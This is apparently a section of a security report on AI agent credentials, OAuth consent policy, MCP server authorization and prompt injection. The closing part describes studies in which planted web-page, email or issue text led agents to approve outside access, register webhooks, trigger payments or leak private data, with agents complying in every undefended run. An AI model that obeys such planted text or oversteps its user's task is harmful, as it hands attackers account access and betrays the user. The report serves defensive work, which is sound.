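Under the proposal, a person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services an agent may use, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator, which runs separately, checks the request against the mandate. The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't misdirect a signature to another site. If the request passes, the authenticator signs it, and the service makes its own checks before issuing a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

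For a high-risk action such as publishing a software package, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone for approval. The approval covers only that action, and an attacker can't reuse it. An agent may pass authority to another agent only through a narrower mandate, which can't add services or actions or expire later than the original. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of each request it allows or refuses.

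From reading the incident reports, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of speed, ease of use or security. There is also no formal proof that the protocol works as intended.

A finished version would still have limits. The hardware can keep a key from leaving the machine, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. An attacker with administrator rights could defeat the software check that fills this gap. People may approve requests without reading them. An agent that follows a malicious instruction could still do anything its mandate allows without fresh approval.

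The design also needs services and identity providers to accept its signatures. If a service accepts neither these signatures nor any of the existing standards the design builds on, the authenticator would obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model. During a gradual rollout, developers would still have old keys on their laptops. Ganesan predicts that the design would have blocked the s1ngularity attack, but that assumes the disk holds no credentials to steal, so an organization would have to find and revoke the old ones before it got that protection.

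## Deciding who may grant an app access through OAuth

Short lifetimes, vaults and key-bound tokens protect a credential after a service has issued it to the right party. They don't help much if an employee approves an attacker's application, because the service then issues valid tokens directly to the attacker. Even key binding fails, since the attacker's application can supply its own key. An organization also needs rules about which employees may approve applications and how much access those employees may grant.

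### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker persuades someone to approve a malicious application on the provider's real consent screen. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), the bureau's September warning, describes attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The attackers pose as officials, journalists or other public figures on a messaging app. The attack works as follows:

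1. The attacker registers an application with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, gives it a familiar-sounding name and sets it to request broad permissions.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link, for example to a draft article that supposedly needs comments.
3. The victim logs in on the provider's real page and clicks "Allow" on the consent screen.
4. The attacker's application receives tokens and can read mail and files without another login.

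Checking the web address doesn't expose a malicious app, because the login and consent pages are the provider's own. Multi-factor login confirms who is logging in, but it doesn't stop that person from approving the app. A better warning sign is a request for more access than the task needs, such as access to a whole mailbox to open one shared document.

The FBI warns that changing the password does not end the attacker's access, and tells victims to remove the application in their account's security settings. This advice is right even though Google revokes most tokens with mail scopes when the password changes.

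### Device-code phishing

Some devices, such as televisions and printers, have no convenient keyboard for logging in. The device displays a short code, which the user enters in a browser on a phone or computer. After the user logs in, the device receives the tokens. Microsoft points out that nothing ties the code firmly to the user's own session, so the tokens go to whoever requested the code.

In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a code and gets the victim to enter it. The code expires after 15 minutes, so attacks that sent one by email used to fail if the victim read the message too late. In the campaign Microsoft studied in 2026, the phishing page requested a new code when the victim arrived and often copied it to their clipboard. A victim who was already logged in to Microsoft only had to paste the code and confirm.

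Checking the address may not help here either. Huntress, a security company that monitors customers' accounts, confirmed that the login window it examined was Microsoft's own. On the genuine page, the victim completes the multi-factor login and the attacker receives the resulting tokens. A passkey login would also succeed, because the victim is on the right site. Microsoft also found phishing pages that drew an imitation browser window, where the attacker controls what appears in the address bar.

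A rule about approving applications may not stop this attack, since the attacker can request a code for an application the organization already accepts. The organization has to restrict device-code login separately. Microsoft recommends blocking it wherever possible. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (May 2026) advises administrators to find out which business processes depend on device codes before blocking it. It also suggests exempting emergency accounts so the rule can't lock everyone out.

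### EvilTokens and the figure of 340 organizations

Device-code phishing is older than the services that now sell it. Microsoft (2025) described a campaign, active since August 2024, by a group that it linked to Russian interests with moderate confidence. EvilTokens sold the method by subscription. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, gives the price as $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Customers got AI tools for analyzing stolen mailboxes and finding ways to profit from them.

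The often-repeated figure of more than 340 organizations comes from Huntress, which counted 344 affected organizations in five countries between March 2 and March 19, 2026. Huntress didn't name EvilTokens in its original report of March 20, but linked the attacks to the service three days later, working with Flare and other contacts. The dates are consistent with this link, as EvilTokens' first public post appeared on February 16 and Huntress saw the first compromise on February 19.

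This count covers only what one company could see in 18 days. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that Microsoft later counted more than 12,000 inboxes hit at over 10,000 organizations since February. That averages about 1.2 inboxes per organization, so in most cases probably only one employee entered a code.

Microsoft found that the attackers picked out people in financial, executive or administrative roles and searched the mail of those with financial authority for invoices and wire transfers. The value of the same code therefore depended on whose mailbox it opened. Okta describes EvilTokens as supplying low-skilled criminals with the infrastructure, lures and evasion tools they need. This supports the claim that access matters more than skill, at least once someone else has built the tools.

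In September, Microsoft and the nonprofit Health-ISAC obtained court authorization to take EvilTokens offline, and London police arrested two men, who are now on bail. Other attackers still use the method. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* reports a second wave in 2026 that used a different hosting company. Kali365, a competing kit that the FBI warned about in May, first appeared in April.

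### Personal agents and legitimate tools

Employees also give outside software access to company data without being tricked. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a promotional article, lists the ways personal AI agents get into work systems. A consent policy covers only some of these ways.

| How the agent gets access | Does a consent policy control it? | What the employer may see |
| --- | --- | --- |
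| The employee approves an OAuth request or links a work account | Yes | A grant on the employee's account |
| The agent logs in with a saved password | No | What looks like the employee logging in |
| The employee gives it an API key or personal access token | No | A key in the issuing service's list, if it has one |
| The agent runs on the employee's laptop | Only for new grants | Often just the employee's normal activity |

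An agent that controls a browser may be able to approve an OAuth grant itself. The company usually has no contract with the agent's vendor and can't enroll the agent as it would a phone or laptop. When the employee leaves, closing their work account may end the grant, but the vendor keeps any data the agent has already copied.

This access can become dangerous even when the employee and the vendor both act in good faith. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel, for example, was for a genuine product. In Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an article sponsored by Material Security, the company's Rajan Kapoor compares the breaches at Vercel and at Composio, which connects agents to other applications. He argues that in both, attackers used a stolen OAuth token to read mail and files, then moved on to other accounts. He adds that AI agents now use the same kind of access by design.

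Someone who steals an honest vendor's tokens can do whatever a malicious application with the same scopes could do. An honest vendor makes misuse less likely, and it can warn customers and revoke tokens after a theft. But it may hold tokens for thousands of customers, which makes it worth attacking. A reviewer should therefore ask what a thief could do with the application's tokens, even if the vendor is trustworthy.

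### Three approval rules

| Rule | Delay for employees | Main risk | Likely workaround |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees may approve any application | None | One deceived employee can expose a mailbox or file store | Little need for one |
| Employees may approve only listed applications or low-risk scopes | Only for other requests | A listed vendor suffers a break-in, or a "low-risk" scope exposes more than expected | Pasted keys for tools that aren't on the list |
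| An administrator must approve every application | Every new application waits | Administrators approve without checking, possibly for the whole company | Pasted keys, saved passwords and personal accounts |

Official advice differs on whether users should be able to approve applications themselves. According to Maester, which documents security checks for Microsoft's systems, Microsoft recommends letting users approve selected permissions for applications from verified publishers. Under a baseline from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only administrators may approve third-party applications.

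Requiring administrator approval can delay harmless tools too. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* (2025) gives the example of Doodle, a service for scheduling meetings. Doodle requests full access to a user's calendars, so under Microsoft's current default new users can't add it without an administrator. According to a warning from adversarylab (2026), if the organization hasn't set up a way to request approval, the helpdesk gets the requests and has nowhere to send them.

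An employee who needs an agent to finish a report today may not wait for approval. If the service issues API keys, the employee can paste one into the agent and use it immediately. These keys don't appear in the list of OAuth grants, so a strict approval rule can make the list look better while the company's exposure grows. To prevent this, the company should restrict who can create keys as well as who can approve applications.

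For most organizations, the middle rule with a quick review of everything else is probably the best choice. It reserves administrators' time for requests that could expose mail, files or code. One review can also cover many employees. In Google's system, for example, administrators see requests grouped by application, and one decision applies to everyone in the chosen part of the organization. A company whose staff handle very sensitive data may still prefer the strictest rule, provided someone answers requests promptly.

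### Current defaults at Google and Microsoft

Google Workspace is more permissive by default than Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins and permissions.

| | Google Workspace | Microsoft Entra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default for third-party applications | Users may sign in to any of them and grant access to unrestricted data | Users may grant many permissions, but most access to mail, calendars, shared files and Teams chats needs an administrator |
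| Requests for approval | Available once an administrator restricts applications | An administrator must switch on the request process |
| Effect of stricter settings on existing access | Restricting a service, such as Gmail, revokes the tokens of applications the administrator hasn't trusted | Existing grants continue |

Google's documentation can be confusing about the default for apps that no administrator has configured. *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes them as blocked by default. But Google's page on the setting itself marks "Allow users to access any third-party apps" as the default, and explains that the request process applies after an administrator restricts access. The two pages are consistent if the first describes an organization that has already restricted access. Schools have different rules, particularly for users under 18.

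Google administrators can also restrict only the high-risk scopes for Gmail, Drive and Chat, such as those for reading or sending mail. They can use the "Specific Google data" setting to list the scopes a single application may request. This is safer than marking the application "Trusted", which lets it request access to everything.

Microsoft tightened its default consent setting in stages. By August 2025, users needed an administrator's approval to give an app access to all the files and sites they could open. Microsoft then announced the same requirement for mail, calendars, chats and meetings, to take effect by late November (*Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). Microsoft (2026) scheduled eight more permissions, covering contacts, people and tasks, for June and July. An older Microsoft help page still says that users can give an app access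 to their mailbox by default, which is out of date for organizations on the current setting.

The current default also has gaps. Microsoft's list of permissions that users can't grant omits Mail.Send, so an employee could still let an application send mail in their name. Employees can also connect six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, without approval. Microsoft's changes don't affect organizations that chose their own policy, so one that picked the most permissive setting years ago may still have it.

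Besides the main setting, administrators need to check every policy that applies to a user and which applications can grant access themselves. In Entra, a user can approve a request if any one policy allows it, even if another policy excludes it. An application with the permission Application.ReadWrite.All can grant other applications access to most services, though not to Microsoft Graph, the interface for mail, files and other Microsoft 365 data. Anyone who steals that application's credential can grant the same access.

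### Reviewing an AI mail assistant

Suppose a company's ten-person sales team wants an AI assistant that summarizes their mail, drafts replies and suggests meeting times. The company uses Microsoft 365, and the assistant requests four permissions.

| Permission requested | What it allows | What the task needs | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Read, create, change and delete mail, but not send it | Reading messages and saving drafts | Approve |
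| Mail.Send | Send mail as the employee | Nothing, because employees will send the drafts themselves | Refuse |
| Calendars.ReadWrite | Read, create, change and delete events | Knowing when the employee is free | Replace with Calendars.ReadBasic, which leaves out event descriptions and attachments |
| Files.Read.All | Read every file the employee can open | Nothing | Refuse |

**Publisher.** Microsoft has verified the vendor's identity. Verification makes an impostor less likely but doesn't show how well the vendor protects its customers' tokens. The reviewer also checks that the application ID in the request matches the one the vendor publishes, because an attacker could copy the product's name.

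**Token storage.** The vendor keeps refresh tokens in an encrypted database on its own servers. The reviewer asks which programs and employees can decrypt them and learns that only the service that fetches mail can. An attacker who broke into that service could still use the tokens, but someone who stole only a copy of the database couldn't read them without the decryption key.

The assistant gets a new refresh token each time it uses the old one, so the connection could continue for years. The company sets its own limit of six months, after which an administrator will remove the grant unless the sales manager asks for a renewal.

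The company approves the assistant for the ten employees if the vendor supplies a version that requests only Mail.ReadWrite and Calendars.ReadBasic. If the vendor refuses, the company rejects the request, because Files.Read.All would expose every shared folder the sales team can open. The finance team can't join the trial because EvilTokens customers looked for mailboxes like theirs.

A thief with one of the approved version's tokens could still read password-reset messages, or change the bank details in a draft invoice before the employee sends it. The company accepts this risk for ten sales mailboxes but might reasonably refuse it for an administrator's mailbox.

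### Signs that a consent policy is failing

A sudden rise in new API keys after the company tightens its rules suggests that employees are bypassing them. Logins to employees' accounts from an agent vendor's servers also suggest this, because they may mean that people have given the agent their passwords. The company can also compare an employee survey with its list of OAuth grants. If half the staff say they use AI assistants at work but the list shows only a few grants, most of the assistants' access is through other routes.

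If there are few requests, employees may not know how to ask, or may have stopped because nobody answers. Google removes an application from the pending list if no administrator configures it within six months, so the list can be empty even if nobody reviewed the requests. The company should track how long people wait for a decision and how many give up.

Approvals need checking. If administrators approve almost every request in full, they probably aren't comparing the permissions with the task. An old grant with broad access and no current owner is also a warning sign, especially in Entra, where adopting a stricter policy doesn't remove existing grants. If employees who have no device that needs a code still log in with device codes, the exceptions to the block on device-code logins are too broad.

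## Securing the login between agents and tool servers

A consent policy controls which applications may hold a grant, but one approved application may serve many people's agents. A typical example is a remote MCP server that works with users' Notion accounts. Notion treats the server as a single application, so the server has to make sure each agent reaches only its own user's notes.

### Two authorizations for one request

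The first authorization lets the agent use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and the second lets the MCP server use the Notion account. The steps below combine the current MCP specification with the procedure for linking outside accounts in MCP's *Elicitation* (2025).

1. The agent's application calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and names the authorization server that handles its logins.
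2. The application identifies itself to that authorization server and opens the employee's browser. The employee logs in and approves.
3. The authorization server sends a code to the application's redirect address, and the application exchanges it for an access token, as in any OAuth login. A one-time secret proves that the same application started the login, a method called PKCE.
4. The agent calls a tool that needs Notion. The MCP server has no Notion token for this employee, so it returns a link. The application shows the full address and opens it only if the employee agrees.
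5. The MCP server checks that the person in the browser is the employee whose agent made the request. It then sends the browser to Notion's authorization server.
6. The employee approves, and the MCP server stores the resulting Notion tokens under that employee's identity.
7. The application repeats the tool call. The MCP server finds the employee's Notion token and uses it.

The protection works only if the person who approves the link in the browser is also the person whose agent asked for it and whose agent later uses the stored token. The MCP server should identify the caller from the access token it has verified, typically from the "sub" field. It can't rely on a name the agent sends, because the agent could send someone else's name.

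The MCP server must also never give the Notion token to the agent or send the agent's token to Notion.

### No login, or one key for everyone

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional, and some operators leave it out by mistake. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a customer-records server that its owner had meant for internal use. Without a stolen credential or a software flaw, anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses. To prevent this, the server has to check for a valid token on every request, including requests to list its tools.

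A single static key shared by all users keeps strangers out but doesn't identify the caller. If the server also uses one Notion account for everyone, a key leaked from one user's configuration file exposes all the notes in that account. Giving each user a separate key solves the identification problem if the server looks up the user from the key and opens only that user's outside account.

A server with proper logins can make the same mistake if it stores an authorization without recording whose it is. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research by Huang and others, who found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization no matter who makes the next call.

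The July 2026 specification removes the protocol's own sessions, so a server that needs to keep track of a task issues a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the agent sends back with each call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It should store the handle with the user's ID and refuse it from anyone else.

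### A token meant for another service

Suppose the employee also connects to a weather server run by a small vendor, and both MCP servers accept tokens from the company's authorization server. The weather server receives a valid token with every request. If the Notion server checks only that a token is genuine, the vendor or someone who breaks into its server can use the employee's weather token to read the employee's Notion notes.

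An audience check prevents this. The agent's application specifies the MCP server it wants to use when it requests a token, the authorization server records that server's name in the token, and the MCP server rejects any token issued for a different recipient. Binding the token to a key would also stop the vendor from using it, but few deployments can rely on key binding.

The application must always name the tool server it wants a token for, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) note that this protection works only if the authorization server supports it. A reviewer should therefore inspect a real token, or test whether the tool server rejects one issued for another server, rather than accept a claim that the product follows the specification.

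The protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the agent's token to the outside service. The MCP server must get its own token from that service instead. With passthrough, the outside service may record the wrong sender, and its limits for each application may not work. A thief could also send a stolen token through the MCP server to hide where the requests come from.

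### Consent that a proxy reuses

Many outside services require developers to register an application by hand. An MCP server that connects agents to such a service (a proxy) registers once and uses the same identifier for all of them. This can let an attacker skip the consent screen:

1. An employee connects a genuine agent through the proxy and approves access at the outside service. The service leaves a cookie in the browser that records consent for the proxy.
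2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as the redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a login link for that client.
4. The employee clicks. The outside service recognizes the proxy, finds the cookie and shows no consent screen.
5. The proxy sends its authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can use the outside account through the proxy.

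The outside service can't detect the change of client, because it deals only with the proxy. The proxy must therefore show its own consent page for each new client before sending the browser on to the service. The page has to name the client, the permissions and the redirect address. The proxy also has to record approval for each combination of user and client, since a record that says only that the user "has consented" would let a new client use approval given to another.

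### A link that one person starts and another finishes

The account link in steps 4 to 6 can fail in the opposite direction, connecting the victim's account to the attacker's identity. The attacker, a legitimate user of the MCP server, asks to connect a Notion account. The server returns a link, which the attacker sends to an employee who uses the same server. The employee approves the connection, thinking it is for their own agent. The server stores the employee's Notion token under the attacker's identity, and the attacker's agent can then read the employee's notes.

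This is cross-user session fixation, in which the attacker sets up a session and gets someone else to complete it. The usual advice about consent phishing doesn't help much, because the employee approves a genuine application that the company may already have reviewed. Making the link hard to guess doesn't help either, since the attacker received it from the server.

The check in step 5 does help. The link should lead to a page on the MCP server, which compares the person logged in there with the person who started the request. The browser continues to Notion only if they match. If the server instead sends the user a direct link to Notion's consent page, it can't compare them beforehand. A May 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol kept the requirement, and Vercel's *MCP elicitation form vs URL mode* confirms that the July specification still sends people to a browser for credentials and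 outside accounts.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no login requirements for remote servers. The March 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June 2025 revision separated the MCP server from the authorization server and required applications to name the server a token is for. The November 2025 revision added browser links for connecting outside accounts and a way to ask for more permissions during a task.

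The July 2026 changes are smaller. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to authorization and describes them all as established OAuth practice applied to agents. Two matter most for stolen access. An application must now check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response includes that information. It must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate.

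The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets any application register itself with an authorization server. In the preferred replacement, an application's identifier is the web address of a document where its developer lists its name and permitted redirect addresses. An attacker can still publish such a document, but can't add a redirect address to one on another company's site. The replacement is weaker for applications on a user's computer, because a malicious program there can impersonate the local address that receives the authorization code. The protocol keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will probably remain in use well into 2027.

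When an agent needs a further permission, the application should request the new scope along with all those it requested before. This avoids losing a permission that the task still needs, but during a long task the agent may end up with a much broader token than it started with. The operator can limit this by giving the token a short life and starting each new task with the original scopes.

### The May 2026 measurement

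Zhou and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for systems connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Of those, 7,973 replied in a way that identified them as live MCP servers. They checked 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found that one had been misidentified.

| Login | Servers | Share |
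| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

OAuth is much more common here than in Skverer's study of README files, where 8.5% of servers used it. Skverer's sample included servers that run on a user's own machine, which have less need for OAuth.

The 40.55% is a poor estimate of how many servers expose private data. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The customer-records server was the exception they reported. The search engines also miss servers on private networks. The count includes duplicates as well, such as 387 of the 1,118 OAuth servers that the researchers examined more closely.

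The researchers then tested the OAuth logins. They chose the 1,118 servers because these advertised automatic client registration, which made large-scale testing practical. After they removed duplicates, servers that failed or needed a company account, and other unsuitable cases, 119 remained. They connected to these with a coding assistant, recorded the traffic, and changed individual parts of the login to see whether the server would reject the changes. They confirmed each flaw by hand, used their own accounts, and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

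| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone may register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The login works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 |
| The login accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The login accepts a client that never registered | 12 |
| The agent's login uses PKCE but the link to the outside service doesn't | 12 |
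| An attacker can change a redirect address hidden in the link to the outside service | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that ties a response to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The study reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, so the total is approximate.

The result for all 119 servers depends heavily on the first row, because every server in the sample offered automatic registration, which is designed to accept unknown applications. The attacker still has to get someone to open a link and approve the request, but 72 servers hid the redirect address that could have alerted a careful user that the code was going to a stranger. PKCE doesn't help against a malicious client either, because that client starts the login and so knows the one-time secret. The finding is serious for servers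 with automatic registration but can't be extended to the other 1,310 OAuth servers, which the researchers didn't test.

Of the 119 servers, 81 also linked to an outside service, so they had both authorizations to protect. Forty of these sent the address where the final result should go through the user's browser, inside a value that the outside service returns unchanged. Seven accepted an altered address. One of the seven was a server for managing projects and databases, where the flaw could have sent an authorization code to an attacker after a genuine login. A server can prevent this by storing the address itself and sending only a random reference through the browser.

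### The August 2026 audit

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with static keys and those with no login. Most of the difference may come from how each study chose its servers.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the servers came from | Two internet search engines | Eleven sources, including code sites, package indexes and MCP directories |
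| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 over four runs in July 2026 |
| Servers behind the OAuth figure | All 7,973 | 414 that allowed full testing |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% | 106 of 464 in one run, or 22.8% |

Padilla's program tried to connect to servers without logging in and left out those that refused. A server that follows the OAuth steps in the current specification refuses a first request without a token. The audit therefore excluded many of the servers most likely to use OAuth, so its 91.8% figure can't be used as an estimate for MCP servers in general.

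A server without OAuth may still require a login. It may accept an API key or a static token, or answer the opening message without a credential and ask for one only when someone calls a tool. Padilla's discussion, however, calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated". The separate count of 106 open servers among 464 is a better measure of how many servers require no login, though it comes from a single run. Some of the static tokens were empty or easy to guess, so a server that requires one may still be almost as exposed as an open server.

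The audit's most worrying finding was 687 tools that advertised the ability to run commands on the server's computer and required no login. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and inputs. Some might be harmless, but a reviewer should treat each one as dangerous until the operator shows otherwise.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. Both studies collected their data before the July 28 specification, so they can't show whether the specification has helped.

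### Platforms that hold tokens for many developers

Some developers let a shared platform, such as Composio or Smithery, handle account linking. The platform may register one application with Notion, receive the authorization codes for every developer's agents, and store and renew the tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research had demonstrated attacks between applications on integration platforms.

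A shared platform has to track more than a single MCP server does. For each token, it needs to record the developer, that developer's user, the outside service and the authorization server that issued the token. Leaving out any of these could let one customer gain access that belongs to another.

**The user** is the hardest to verify. The platform can recognize a developer by an API key, but it may have only the identifiers that the developer's software sends for its users. Those users may have no account on the platform, so it has no login to check when someone opens an account link. An attacker who uses one developer's agent could start a link and send it to another user of that agent, as in the Notion example. To prevent this, the platform can return the browser to the developer's site, which checks that the logged-in user is the one who started the link. The platform should make the new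 connection usable only after that check.

**The authorization server** could belong to an attacker if any developer can add a connector. The attacker could then try to confuse the platform about which server a user is logging in to, so that it sends an authorization code from Notion to the attacker's server. The issuer check in the July specification is meant to stop this mix-up attack, but the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the response. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it does, the platform may proceed without the check. Using a different redirect address for each connector would give the platform another way to tell the responses apart.

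**The developer** matters because Notion's consent screen may show only the platform's name. A user's consent to one developer's agent could then also cover another developer's agent, which is the proxy problem on a larger scale. The platform needs its own consent page that names the developer and the agent.

These checks decide whether one customer can get into another's connections. They offer no protection if an attacker breaks into the token store itself.

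### Tests for accepting or rejecting a server

The reviewer needs the operator's permission, two test users, and an outside account with no real data for each user. Most of these tests take a few minutes, but those that change a login need someone familiar with OAuth.

| Test | Passing result |
| --- | --- |
| List the tools, then call a harmless one, without a token | The server refuses both requests |
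| Link the first user's outside account, then call the same tool as the second user | The server asks the second user to link an account and returns none of the first user's data |
| As the second user, send the first user's name or state handle | The server returns nothing that belongs to the first user |
| Present a valid token meant for another server | The server refuses it |
| Change the redirect address in a login request | The authorization server refuses the login |
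| Leave out PKCE, or use its weak "plain" form | The authorization server refuses the login |
| Redeem an authorization code twice | The second attempt fails |
| Approve one client, then connect a new one in the same browser | A consent page names the new client, its permissions and its redirect address |
| Start an account link as the first user and open it in the second user's browser | The server stops before the outside service's consent page |
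| Send the agent's application a login response that names the wrong authorization server | The application discards the code |

Tests from outside may not show whether the server gets its own token for the external service or forwards the agent's, so the operator has to answer that question. A configuration file or a log entry with the secret removed would be better evidence than a verbal assurance.

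A company should reject any server that lets one test user reach another's data, accepts a token issued for another server, or completes an account link for the wrong person. It should also reject a server with no login, unless the server offers only public information, holds no credentials for other systems and can't change anything. A static key can be acceptable if each user has a separate one. The OAuth tests then don't apply to the agent's login, but they still apply to any link with an outside service.

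The company needs a more flexible rule for open client registration, because 114 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested would fail a strict one. It can ask the operator to accept only approved clients. If the operator can't do that, the consent page has to show the client's name and exact redirect address. The company should then connect only accounts whose exposure it could tolerate if an employee approved the wrong client.

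## Preventing untrusted text from using an agent's access

A tool server can pass every login test and still carry out an attacker's request. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a bug report, and doesn't need to steal a credential. A language model receives instructions and reading material as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of such an attack depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is.

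Such attacks appear to be rare on GitHub but well aimed. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) for text that GitHub hides from people but agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run tests. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project's setup. The search would have missed any attack written in visible text.

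### How a read-only task becomes a payment

In the earlier invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asked only for a summary of an inbox, but a stranger's email in it led to a payment. The first agent, which had permission to read, left out the read-only limit when it passed the stranger's request to the finance agent. The finance agent had permission to pay and no record that the user wanted only a summary. The payment service received a valid credential but not the user's task or the source of the request, so it could not tell that anything was wrong.

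Besides passing the limit along, Surapani and colleagues propose labeling each piece of text with its source and requiring new authorization for any write after an agent has read outside content. This would help even if one agent held both permissions. But it would make the mail assistant tedious to use, because the assistant reads outside mail in almost every task and would need approval for almost every reply.

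### "The Agent Clicks Approve"

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could make an agent give an outsider lasting access to an account. The agents used a browser where the user was already signed in. They ran on the production models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

In the consent task, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page said the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the default positive option. A link led to a consent screen on another site, where an outside application requested access to the user's account.

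In the webhook task, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide contained a request to register a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends data, for the account's billing events. The attacker controlled that address.

Neither note contained an instruction to ignore the user. The agents approved the permission even though the consent screen showed "privileged" in its name and one version included a request to review the details before approving.

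The main defense, which Hossen calls an authority envelope gate, was a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorizes, either an application and account or a webhook address, and it refuses anything else. The list was empty for both attack tasks because the user had not named anything to approve or register.

| Test | Runs in which the agent sent the request | Runs in which the action completed |
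| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, no defense | 73 of 73 | 73 of 73 |
| Attack, check at the service | 70 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Consent attack, policy given to Claude Haiku 4.5 as an instruction | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Attack task with a harmless note | 0 of 92 | 0 of 92 |
| Task that names the action, check at the service | 73 of 73 | 73 of 73 |
| Task that names a different account, check at the service | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

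The 73 undefended attacks were 53 consent runs and 20 webhook runs. Hossen planned the same number with the check in place, but three webhook runs never started because the browser failed, so only 70 ran. The 73 runs in the fifth row are a separate set in which the user had asked for the action.

The result of 0 out of 70 mostly confirms that the check worked as written, because with an empty list the service had to reject every request. The more informative results are that the agents sent the forbidden request every time and that the check allowed every authorized one. The agents also retried after a refusal, sending 103 requests in the 70 runs, so a check has to work on every attempt.

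The two models differed in the last row, where the user had authorized access to one account but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval in all 5 of its runs. GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and did not submit the approval in any of its 8 runs.

The policy instruction stated that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval. With this instruction, 7 of 10 attacks succeeded on the neutral pages, but only 1 of 10 succeeded on an earlier set of pages that marked the note as untrusted and used the term "OAuth consent". With 10 runs each, the exact rates are uncertain, but a defense may look much better on test pages that label the attack. The instruction also had a drawback, as 1 of 10 authorized approvals did not go through.

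Hossen ran the service on a local machine with no login step, and it recorded approvals without issuing tokens. A real provider might ask for a password again or require an administrator's consent. The service also received a correct list from a configuration file or from a simple program that recognized only the two expected forms of authorized task. Working out the list from an ordinary request would introduce errors. The wording of the note also mattered. On the earlier pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with an older OpenAI model. The result of 73 out of 73 therefore applies only to the two agents and two direct notes tested.

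### The permissions behind three other cases

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on test repositories, often listed as an incident, in which a hostile issue led an agent to copy private material into a public pull request. The user had asked the agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, only to look at a public repository's issues. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad. **The harm came from letting the agent both access every private repository and write to a public one.** The server's code worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

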